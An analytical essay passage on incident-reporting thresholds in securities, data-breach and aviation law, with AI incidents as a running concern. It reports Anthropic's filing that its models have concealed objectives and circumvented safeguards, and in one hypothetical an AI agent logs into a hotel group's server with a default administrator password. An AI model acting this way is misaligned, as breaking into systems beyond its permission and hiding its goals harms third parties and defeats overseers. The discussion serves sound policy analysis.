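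Amir and colleagues provide better evidence, although their data predate Item 1.05. They compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell about five times as far when withheld attacks came out as they did after voluntary disclosures, whereas they should have barely moved if companies had withheld only trivial attacks. Amir and colleagues estimated that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already thought it at least 40% likely that one had occurred. Some of the fall in prices may have been punishment for the secrecy, but they concluded that companies had withheld the more severe attacks. A materiality threshold does not explain this, since those attacks were the most likely to exceed it, and managers' wish to avoid bad news is a better explanation.

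Strauss and colleagues think Item 1.05, backed by strong enforcement, has made disclosures faster and easier to compare. Enforcement has since become less certain. In October 2024 the SEC fined four companies for playing down intrusions connected with the 2020 attack on the software supplier SolarWinds. One of them, Unisys, paid $4 million after describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. But a judge had already dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds itself in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

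In May 2025 the American Bankers Association and four other financial trade groups, which represent companies that have to file, petitioned the SEC to rescind the item. They argued that early publicity can help attackers and interfere with confidential reports to the authorities, and that companies still found it hard to choose between the two items. They also complained that criminals used the rule for extortion. In November 2023, before companies had to comply, the ransomware group AlphV reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for not disclosing the attack. According to the petitioners, investors would still learn of material incidents through the older disclosure rules if the item were rescinded.

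The item has not been abolished so far, and Merken and Scarcella described the duty as current law in September 2026. Abolishing it would have little effect on the reporting of near misses, most of which it already excludes, but investors would lose a common deadline and format for reports of large incidents.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed to offer shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Its shares were trading by 27 November, when the chief financial officer sold some for about $90 each (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*). A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks of buying them, so the offering filing shows what the reasonable-investor test can make a leading AI developer disclose.

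Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's description of risks at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. Nolan counted about 94 pages out of roughly 300. As well as the usual warnings about competition and regulation, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said misaligned behaviour by the models it uses internally could undermine its safety research or lead to models operating outside its intended controls. It also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might therefore become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

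This last warning is useful to engineers as well as investors because it concerns a weakness in the measurements people use to judge other risks. It also describes something already happening. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares for IPO* (2026) quotes a similar admission, that Anthropic's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". After *In re Alphabet*, the words "have been" help a company's lawyers because they make it hard to argue that Anthropic presented a past failure as merely possible, even though they don't identify any failure.

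The risk factors that Nolan and ABC News quote describe types of failure without giving the date, the model involved, the safeguard that failed or the organisation affected. By October, Anthropic had told the public elsewhere that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and ABC News illustrated its article on the prospectus with a picture about the false tip to the Philadelphia police. An investor could learn from the quoted warnings that safeguards fail, but they lack the detail an engineer would need to prevent the next failure.

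Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment included new text on AI safety. The October quotations therefore can't show how much the final prospectus disclosed about particular incidents.

The details may have been left out for innocent reasons. Anthropic had already published accounts of the test incidents, so they were part of the total mix of information available to investors, and repeating them might have added little. Their direct cost was probably trivial for a company that, according to Rijo, took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Even a $10 million failure would have been about 0.06% of that.

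AI failures can also go unreported because each one changes the estimated risk too little to be material, even when the overall risk is clearly material. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who accepted even the lower figure would find the overall risk material, since a 10% chance of losing everything could reduce the value of the shares by up to a tenth. If a particular failure in a test led the same investor to raise the estimate from 10% to 10.1%, the expected loss would rise by at most 0.1% of the company's value, or $1.4 billion. That is a lot of money, but it would probably change few investors' decisions about the shares. Fifty such failures would together raise the estimate to 15%, even if none was material on its own.

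Critics have disagreed about what was wrong with the filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and played down the danger "quite a lot" in order to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing was written for investors, and argued that AI companies need a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti's complaint is about securities law, since a company can write another 70,000 words and still cover only what might happen to its shares.

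Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct" and the long-term benefit of humanity. This is close to the double materiality that some companies use in their sustainability reports, but the duty governs how the directors run the company and does not change what the SEC requires it to disclose. Delaware law lets only sufficiently large shareholders sue to enforce the duty, so someone harmed by an Anthropic model could not use it to demand an incident report.

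### A proposed AI item on Form 8-K

Strauss and colleagues want to extend the cybersecurity rule to AI. They propose a new item on Form 8-K for material AI incidents and a standing section on AI in the annual report, where companies would explain who oversees their systems, how they test them and how they respond when something goes wrong. The SEC would first publish guidance with examples of material incidents, such as major outages, systematic model failures and errors that require a company to compensate many customers.

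Strauss and colleagues base this argument on 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Most of the filings concerned business deals and financial results, and safety rarely came up. A language model sorted the 7,440 filings with enough text by tone, and found 4,952 positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. Companies most often reported AI's effects on them under the voluntary Item 8.01, which suggests to Strauss and colleagues that companies were unsure where such news belonged or whether it was material. The largest technology companies each made 9 to 14 filings in almost three years, which is more than the average of 4.5 per company but not many for companies at the centre of the AI boom.

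The evidence suggests that investors who rely on these filings learn a good deal about AI's commercial promise and very little about what goes wrong. It doesn't show how many failures went unreported, because nobody had a list of failures to compare the filings with. A company that signs ten AI contracts and has no serious failures would make the same positive disclosures as one that hides its failures.

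Strauss and colleagues also wanted to bring private AI developers into the public reporting system. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the threshold for public reporting from 500 shareholders to 2,000, or 500 who are not wealthy or experienced enough to count as accredited investors. Employees paid in shares do not count towards the total, and a fund that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. In their brief, they propose counting the people behind such funds and requiring companies to register once they have raised, for example, $1 billion privately. In October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both outside the system. Anthropic has since joined it by listing its shares, but other developers can stay private for as long as investors will fund them.

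The proposed item would require a company to report an AI change or failure that "had a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance, or financial results". In the near miss described earlier, an agent used an old password to reach an outside server and did no harm there. The developer's operations continued, no customer noticed, and the financial results didn't change, so only an effect on compliance could plausibly make the incident reportable. The company might have a large enough compliance problem if some other law made the escape reportable, or if the agent had broken the law by entering the server.

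The brief suggests a list of warning signs that staff should pass on to the people responsible for disclosure, including unusual changes in how often a model produces harmful output or users get around its safeguards. It also says that these signs would not by themselves make an event material. An escape could therefore reach the company's lawyers, who would ask about its effect on the business and correctly conclude that no filing was due. This would be better than having no record of the escape, but other developers would still learn nothing from it.

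The escape would be more likely to lead to a filing if the developer took it seriously. Strauss and colleagues list "impactful changes to safety guardrails" among the events that the SEC's guidance should cover. A developer that suspended a product for a month and rebuilt its test environments might have to report the disruption, while one that changed the password and carried on would not. Because the more cautious response could lead to a public filing about an AI incident, managers who dislike bad news would have a reason to prefer the smaller repair.

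## Data-breach law and harm to the people whose data was exposed

Data-breach laws require a company to consider the people whose personal data it has lost or exposed, whereas securities law requires it to consider its investors. The duty to notify usually has two conditions. The incident must have exposed personal data of a kind the law covers, and the exposure must put the people concerned at risk. If an incident exposes no personal data, the first condition isn't met, so the company doesn't assess the second.

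US state laws cover only certain data, generally a person's name together with something like a driving licence, passport or credit card number (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, 2011). The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person.

### Three levels of risk in the GDPR

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Under this definition, an attack that locks a hospital out of its patient records for an afternoon is a personal data breach even if nobody copied anything.

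Under Article 33(1), as reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, a company must notify its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. If the company doesn't yet have all the facts, it can send them in stages. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the breach is likely to result in a *high* risk to them. It need not do so if, for example, it had encrypted the data or has since acted to remove the high risk.

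Article 33(5) requires the company to document every personal data breach, including those it doesn't have to report. The record must set out the facts, the effects and what the company did in response, and the authority can ask to see it.

A payroll company could have a breach at any of the three levels. If an employee emails a list of names and job titles to the wrong colleague, who deletes it, the company only has to record the mistake. If the list goes to an outside customer and includes home addresses, the company probably also has to notify the authority. If a criminal steals bank details and passport scans, the company also has to tell the people whose data was stolen.

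Companies must record every breach but report only some of them. The recording requirement addresses one way failures disappear, which is that nobody writes them down. The record must also describe what happened, so it may contain the chain of causes an engineer would need. But it stays inside the company unless the authority asks for it, and other companies don't see it.

### The proposal to report only high-risk breaches

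In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several EU digital laws. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) explains that companies would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. Articles 33 and 34 would then have the same threshold, so the authority would no longer hear about breaches that pose some risk but not a high one.

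| Risk to the people concerned | Current GDPR | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Record it | Record it |
| Some risk, but not high | Record it and notify the authority within 72 hours | Record it |
| High | Record it, notify the authority within 72 hours and tell the people affected | Record it, notify the authority within 96 hours and tell the people affected |

The change would also reverse the default when a company can't tell how serious a breach is. At present, a company must notify unless risk is unlikely, so it should report an unfamiliar failure whose consequences it can't predict. Under the new wording, it would have to notify only if high risk is likely, so the same uncertainty would be a reason not to report. This matters most for new technologies, where nobody has much experience estimating the risk.

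A June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), leaves the duty to keep records unchanged. It would also have the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national authorities, publish lists of circumstances that are and are not likely to create a high risk, and review them at least every three years. The lists would make the test easier to apply, but they can include only circumstances somebody has foreseen, and AI changes a lot in three years.

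The proposal is not yet law. *Daten-Omnibus* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the position the member states agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the high-risk threshold and the 96-hour deadline. The member states want companies to report through national portals instead of the single EU portal that the Commission proposed (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, which it should settle in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

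The authorities that would receive fewer reports support the higher threshold. The EDPB's press release *Digital Omnibus* predicted that the change would greatly reduce paperwork "without affecting the protection of individuals' personal data". That may well be right, since people at high risk would still hear about a breach. But a national authority that receives reports of moderate breaches can notice when forty companies make the same mistake. Under the proposal, each company would still have a record of its own breach, but the authority would have no particular reason to ask for it.

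### State exemptions and the 500-person line

The US has no comprehensive federal breach law, as Merken and Scarcella note, so the threshold depends on where the affected people live. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) classified the laws of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. In their table, 33 of the 51 laws apply when an unauthorised person acquires the data, and 14 apply as soon as one gains access to it. The other four apply only if someone has misused the data or might misuse it.

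Thirty of the 51 laws also have a no-harm exemption, which lets a company skip notification if it concludes that the breach is unlikely to harm the people affected. Suppose an employer accidentally sends a supplier the names and Social Security numbers of 300 former staff. The supplier opens the file, then deletes it and confirms this in writing. In California, which has no such exemption, the employer would probably have to notify all 300 because an unauthorized person acquired their data. In Florida, which has one, the employer could reasonably conclude that harm was unlikely and not notify them.

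The company makes this decision itself, just as it decides what is material to investors. As a check, Florida requires a company that relies on the exemption to write down its reasons, keep them for five years and send them to the state within 30 days, so the state would learn about the misdirected file even though the former staff would not. If the 300 people lived all over the country, the employer would still have to write to the Californians among them, so the exemptions probably have the most effect on local breaches.

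The federal breach rule for health data, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors. Any improper use or disclosure of unsecured patient data counts as a reportable breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data was compromised. One factor is whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the data. The organisation must tell every affected patient within 60 days of discovering the breach, even if only one patient is affected.

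The number of patients affected determines when the organisation must tell the Department of Health and Human Services. If a breach affects 500 people or more, the organisation must tell the department within 60 days of discovering it, and the department publishes the breach on its website. If it affects fewer than 500, the organisation records it in a log and reports it within 60 days after the end of the calendar year. A clinic that discovered a breach on 2 January 2026 would have until 3 March 2026 to report it if it affected 500 patients, but until 1 March 2027 if it affected 499.

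For 2022, the department received about 64,000 reports of small breaches and about 630 of large ones. A threshold that excluded small breaches would have removed 99% of these reports, whereas HIPAA only delays them. A delay of up to 14 months is still a serious drawback if a risk is growing quickly. The size of a breach is also a poor guide to its value as an early warning. If a clinic's AI agent finds a new way around access controls and opens one patient's file, the clinic can wait until the following year to report it.

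### An agent that reads no personal data

In a hypothetical example, a travel company asks its AI agent to fetch a hotel group's latest room prices. The hotel group's website returns an error, so the agent finds the manual for the group's booking software online and logs in to the server with the default administrator password printed in it. It sees a folder of prices and a folder of guest records. It opens the price list, copies it and logs out. The server's logs show that the agent never opened the guest folder.

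The hotel group has had a security incident, but not a personal data breach under the GDPR, because nobody gained access to personal data or lost, changed or disclosed any. It therefore doesn't have to notify the regulator under Article 33(1) or individuals under Article 34, or record the intrusion under Article 33(5), which covers only personal data breaches. If the agent had accidentally locked staff out of the guest records for an afternoon, the hotel group would have had a breach to record. US state laws would not require a notice either, because nobody acquired or gained access to the types of data they list. If the hotel group is publicly traded, the intrusion is also unlikely to be material to its investors.

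Engineers would learn from this incident that an ordinary error message can lead this agent to break into somebody else's server, and that the booking software still accepts a password anyone can look up. Nothing protected the guests except that the agent didn't need their records for its task. If the next task had been to check whether a traveller's booking had gone through, the agent might have opened the guest folder.

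Invented numbers can illustrate how long the pattern could stay hidden. Suppose 300 hotel groups use the software, agents break in five times a month at random among them, and one break-in in 50 involves opening a guest record. On average, ten months and 50 break-ins would pass before any group had a personal data breach to consider reporting, and there is a 37% chance that ten months would pass without such a breach. After ten months, more than nine in ten of the affected groups would have seen only one break-in, and each might reasonably think it was a fluke.

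The agent's developer might be able to see the whole pattern, but breach laws put the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data. The software's maker would also want to know about its default password, but the hotel group has no duty under these laws to tell the maker. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, lets organisations report near misses voluntarily, so the hotel group could tell a national cybersecurity authority.

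The outcome also depends on the quality of the logs. If the hotel group couldn't tell which folders the agent had opened, it might have to assume that the agent had read the guest records, and report a breach. Good logs are essential for learning from the incident, but here the hotel group can also use them to prove that it doesn't have to report it.

A lower threshold alone would not have made the lesson public. If the agent had opened the guest folder, the guests might have received letters telling them which details it had seen and how to protect themselves. They would have had little use for an account of the error message or the default password, but other hotel groups would have needed one, and breach laws don't require anyone to send it to them.

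### What notification laws achieve

Researchers have mostly tested these laws by measuring their effect on identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues used complaints made from 2002 to 2009 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in complaints between states that had a law and states that didn't yet. This accounts for permanent differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%, or 5.7% in a working version of the paper.

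That benefit is modest, and it is hard to be sure the laws caused it. In an FTC survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 56% of identity theft victims didn't know how the thief had got their details, and only 12% traced the theft to their dealings with a company. The complaints also depend on victims noticing the theft and deciding to report it.

Romanosky and colleagues chose not to count breaches, because a notification law makes companies disclose breaches they would previously have kept quiet. The number of known breaches can then rise even if actual breaches are falling. The worked example has the same problem, since a lower threshold looks just like a growing risk.

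Vaaler and Greenwood did count breaches, using a list compiled by a non-profit organisation from 2005 to 2019. They found no significant fall in the number of breaches or of records exposed, and described their estimates as precise enough to be evidence of no effect. But a precise estimate doesn't solve the problem Romanosky and colleagues identified. If a law prevented one breach in ten and revealed a similar number that would otherwise have stayed hidden, the number of known breaches would hardly change.

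Vaaler and Greenwood's results on identity theft don't have this particular problem, but they are also discouraging. They found a significant fall in one measure of identity theft between 2005 and 2010, consistent with the earlier study, but no significant change over the full 15 years. Any benefit may have faded as notices became routine and stolen data became easier to sell.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, suggests that the effects of individual provisions differ widely from the average. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states without it, chosen to match the adopting state's earlier record of identity theft. This avoids a weakness of the older designs, which can use early adopters as a baseline for later ones while the early adopters' figures are still changing in response to the law.

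Requiring companies to notify state regulators and extending the duty to breaches of encrypted data each reduced identity theft reports by about 10%. The basic duty to notify consumers and the right to sue each reduced reports by only 3% to 5%. In states that made companies disclose a breach even when they thought the risk of harm was low, reports rose by about 5%.

This last result is the best evidence in favour of a threshold. It may arise because people who receive too many harmless notices stop reading them and then miss the important ones. But the study measured complaints, which could rise without any increase in theft if a letter about a breach prompts people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed or ignored.

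Kesari's findings also bear on the European proposal. The benefit of notifying regulators is a reason for caution about cutting the reports they receive, while the apparent harm from low-risk disclosures is a reason to keep a high threshold for letters to the public. The EU already has separate thresholds for notifying regulators and individuals, and the proposal would merge them. Kesari did not test a rule like the EU's current one, under which regulators hear about moderate risks and individuals don't, so it is unclear how much, if anything, would be lost by merging the thresholds.

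*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) concludes that it is "far from settled" whether data-breach laws are effective.

None of these results shows whether companies learn from each other's breaches. Identity theft could fall because customers freeze their credit, because companies fear bad publicity, or because one company fixes a flaw after reading about another's mistake. A count of breaches can't separate these causes either. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) came closer by tracking what companies did. It recorded when 213,810 companies updated their web server software and applied security patches before and after California passed its law, and compared companies inside and outside the law's reach. But a company may install a patch because it fears having to disclose a breach, without having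 learned from another company's breach.

For a direct test, researchers could take breaches whose causes had become public, find other companies with the same flaws, and measure whether they fixed them sooner than similar companies fixed unpublicised flaws. Vaaler and Greenwood suspect that the laws have had weak results partly because information circulates poorly. They propose a federal body of experts to set common standards and publish breach data in an accessible form.

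### Laws written to protect individuals

Legislators wrote breach laws mainly to protect individuals, so it may be unfair to criticise the laws for failing to teach engineers anything. Romanosky and colleagues quote the stated purposes of several, including California's, which was to help consumers protect their financial security, and Hawaii's, which was "to alleviate the growing plague of identity theft". You can freeze your credit if a stranger has your Social Security number, but you can't do anything useful if an AI agent visited a server and ignored your booking. A letter about it would cost money to send and might make you less likely to read the next one.

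This is a good defence of the threshold for notices to individuals, but a weaker one for reports to authorities, which can read about a harmless break-in without alarming anyone. Joe Simitian, a California legislator, wrote that the state's law should give organisations an incentive to improve their security, as well as protect individuals. A break-in that happened to expose no data can reveal poor security just as clearly as one that did.

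Still, a data protection authority may be the wrong place to send reports of every break-in. Its staff work to protect personal data, and they may lack the time or expertise to investigate why an AI agent tried a default password. Extending the GDPR to cover the hotel group's incident would give them more reports to process, with no guarantee that the software's maker or the other 299 hotel groups would hear about it.

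## Aviation and drones, where some reports need no damage

Aviation rules list many kinds of harmless event in advance, so an airline may have to report an event that caused no injury or damage. Breach law had no such category for the hotel group's harmless intrusion. In the US, accidents must be reported because of the harm they cause, and most listed incidents because of the type of event. Aviation workers can also report anything else that worries them.

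### Substantial damage and listed incidents

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, known as Part 830, sets out what aircraft operators must report to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates transport accidents. It defines an accident as an occurrence in which a person dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft receives "substantial damage", between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off. Serious injuries include those that need more than 48 hours in hospital and broken bones other than simple fractures of fingers, toes or the nose.

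Damage is substantial if it impairs the aircraft's structural strength, performance or flight characteristics and would normally require major repair or replacement of the affected part. The rule excludes damage limited to a single engine, dented skin, small holes, ground damage to propeller or rotor blades, and damage to landing gear, tyres, flaps, brakes or wingtips. These exclusions apply regardless of cost, so if one of an airliner's two engines fails and the crew lands safely, the ruined engine does not make the event an accident, even though a jet engine can cost more than $10 million.

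Section 830.5 also lists incidents that the operator must report immediately, most of them regardless of harm. They include a flight-control failure, a fire in flight, an airliner landing on a taxiway, and a crew member too ill to perform normal duties. If a captain faints and the co-pilot lands without trouble, the airline must still notify the NTSB. Some items depend on damage, such as more than $25,000 of damage to property other than the aircraft, or damage to a helicopter's rotor blades that requires major repair or replacement.

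The operator must also file a written report within ten days of an accident, but after a listed incident it must file one only if the NTSB asks. In both cases it must preserve the flight recordings and other records, which may show the chain of causes.

Any list of reportable events has gaps. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and descended to about 60 feet before climbing away. The rule covers an airliner that lands on a taxiway, so its wording doesn't seem to cover one that pulls up before touching down. The cockpit voice recorder recorded over the approach during later flights, so investigators never heard what the pilots had said.

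Some equipment faults must be reported too. The *Service difficulty reports* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires commuter and charter operators to report even a false fire warning in flight. Fifty such warnings from the same model of sensor would suggest a defect, even if each was only a nuisance by itself.

### Voluntary reports to NASA

In 1974, a TWA flight crashed near Dulles after an earlier near miss that only United's pilots had heard about. The crash showed that airlines needed a way to share such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, asked NASA to run a reporting system because NASA doesn't punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in April 1976, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report any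 event or hazard, however minor.

A pilot who reports a mistake also gets limited protection. According to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
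- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may call the reporter for more detail. They then remove anything that identifies the reporter, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of submission, and destroy the original. This protects the reporter but prevents anyone from following up years later with a new question.

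Raw counts of voluntary reports are a poor measure of risk because they depend on how much people fly and how willing they are to report. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, compared with about 400 a month when the system was new, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous over that period. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, reports fell 39% from the year before.

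The reports are more useful for finding particular hazards. By the end of 2023, NASA had sent 7,436 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA has no power to order such changes.

The system misses events that nobody noticed or thought worth reporting. The promise of immunity gives pilots the strongest reason to report when they may have broken a rule, so a pilot who followed every instruction and still passed too close to a helicopter has less to gain from reporting it.

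### Annex 13 and the European regulation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, maintained by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, sets the international standards for investigating accidents. It defines a "serious incident" as one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident, and notes that a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result. If two airliners miss each other by ten metres, the case for investigating is therefore much the same as if they had collided. To classify an incident as serious, someone has to judge how probable an accident was. Countries must investigate serious incidents involving aircraft heavier than 2,250 kg, but can choose whether to investigate lesser ones.

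EU Regulation 376/2014 requires far more reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed occurrences that may pose a significant safety risk, including collision-avoidance alarms, within 72 hours of learning of them. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. Anything outside the list can be reported voluntarily.

The regulation also requires somebody to study the reports. If an organisation identifies an actual or potential risk, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months. The reports go into a shared European database, though the public can't freely read them. The GDPR, by contrast, requires companies to record small data breaches but does not ensure that anyone compares them.

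### Drones and rockets

The reporting rules for small drones depend much more on harm. Under 14 CFR 107.9, a remote pilot must report to the FAA within ten days if a flight seriously injures someone, makes anyone lose consciousness, or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Under this rule, a pilot whose drone falls from 100 metres must report it if it cracks a $600 windscreen, but not if it lands on the pavement a metre from a child, even though the second fall came closer to killing someone.

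Part 830 also applies to drones. Destroying a drone counts as an accident only if the drone has an airworthiness certificate, which most small drones lack. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011) used a weight threshold of 300 pounds instead. But the NTSB has told drone operators that a true "fly-away", in which the drone stops responding to its pilot and does not follow its programmed fallback, is a flight-control failure and must be reported even if it does no harm. Operators do not have to report a drone that loses its radio link and returns home as programmed.

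Commercial space launches have a broader threshold. Under the FAA's 2020 rules, mishaps include deaths, serious injuries and substantial damage, but also the failure of a safety-critical system, the unplanned loss of a vehicle and a launch that does not go as planned. The older definition of a launch accident set a $25,000 threshold for damage to property unconnected to the launch.

The newer rules also let a company agree with the FAA in advance that certain damage during a test will not count as a mishap. Before the fourth test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket in June 2024, for example, the FAA accepted that losing the ship during re-entry because of a heat-shield failure would not require an investigation. This is sensible when engineers are testing a part to its limits, and they still learn from the failure. But other launch companies may not hear about it.

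### Recorded warnings over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes the collision as the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

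The jet was circling to land on runway 33. The approach to that runway crosses the river above Route 4, a helicopter route along the east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculates that a helicopter at that altitude directly over the bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and even less if the helicopter strayed over the water. The Army crew's altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low. Controllers were relying on the helicopter's pilots to see and avoid the jet, but the instructor pilot had probably mistaken other lights for the jet's.

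A very similar near miss had happened at the same spot on 24 May 2013. According to The Air Current, a controller trying to keep a helicopter clear of a regional jet accidentally turned the helicopter the wrong way, and the jet aborted its landing just in time. Controllers at the airport then formed a working group on helicopters and proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach.

In the years that followed, several separate systems recorded close calls around the airport.

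| Source | Who could see it | Period | Close calls near the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | Airlines and a shared industry programme | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 with helicopters |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA and the shared programme | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 with helicopters |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA and the shared programme | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 with helicopters |
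| FAA database of near midair collisions | Public until 2021, then the FAA | January 1987 to March 2021 | 30 of all kinds |
| NASA's reporting system | Public | 1988 to 2024 | 33 with helicopters |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | October 2019 to February 2025 | None |
| FAA radar data | FAA | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 within 500 feet, on two helicopter routes |

Some of these reports probably describe the same event. Even so, the NTSB concluded that people had reported an average of more than one close call a month in the four years before the accident.

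Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, made the larger number public in March 2025 and attributed it to a voluntary reporting system. According to the final report, the counts came from radar, so an encounter could be counted even if nobody noticed or reported it.

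Not all 15,214 encounters should be counted as near misses. A helicopter pilot may pass half a mile from an airliner, in plain view and with a controller's permission, and the radar data do not identify such cases. The 85 closest encounters, about two a month, are more worrying.

### What the thresholds hid

One threshold did hide part of the danger. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that first announces nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, commands the pilots to climb or descend. PSA required its pilots to report the commands but not the traffic announcements. During descent, the system suppresses the commands below about 900 feet, partly because it would otherwise issue too many unnecessary ones near airports. PSA's pilots therefore didn't have to report a conflict in the last part of an approach, where the collision happened. The crew received a traffic announcement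 about 20 seconds before impact, which they wouldn't have had to report if they had landed safely.

From 2021 to 2024, helicopters near the Washington airport set off 5,328 recorded traffic announcements in airliners but only 78 commands to climb or descend. A record limited to commands would have left out almost 99% of these alarms. It would also have made the airport look fairly safe, because its rate of 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights was below the national average of 21.7 and ranked 114th of 257 airports.

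The shared industry programme had identified some risk near two bridges farther from the runways, but the altitude limit kept it from detecting such alarms closer to the airport. Recording failed as well as reporting, because about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport weren't set up to save the earlier announcements in their airlines' safety data.

The FAA had the radar data, the controllers' reports and limited access to the pilots' reports and alarm data, so these gaps don't explain why it failed to act. Its automated risk tool flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them largely for compliance with the rules and classified none as a near midair collision. The FAA used a second radar system mainly to study efficiency, and did not routinely analyse how close aircraft came to one another.

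There was also no agreed threshold for when aircraft were too close. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reported that the first and later estimates of close encounters conflicted. Without an agreed threshold, an analyst can't easily compare airports or tell whether one is getting worse.

PSA had no access to the radar data, and the alarm data it received through the shared programme arrived three to six months late. PSA saw no heightened risk of a collision with a helicopter. The Army did not take part in the programme and did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety analysis. Its pilots had filed no near-miss reports about the area. The NTSB later found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights through the relevant part of Route 4 had exceeded the maximum altitude at least once, which the Army had not known.

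Helicopter operators often did not know they had set off an alarm in an airliner, because the FAA had no established process for telling them. One operator changed its procedures after receiving existing records of these alarms.

The controllers had correctly identified the danger. According to members of their working group, they again raised the idea of moving Route 4 after 2013. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay for government continuity or security, but the NTSB found no written record of the requests or of any reply. The group later proposed marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the collision later happened. The FAA rejected this because its charts used the term only for hazards on the ground. The FAA also couldn't document the annual reviews of the route chart that its own rules required.

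### What the collision implies about thresholds

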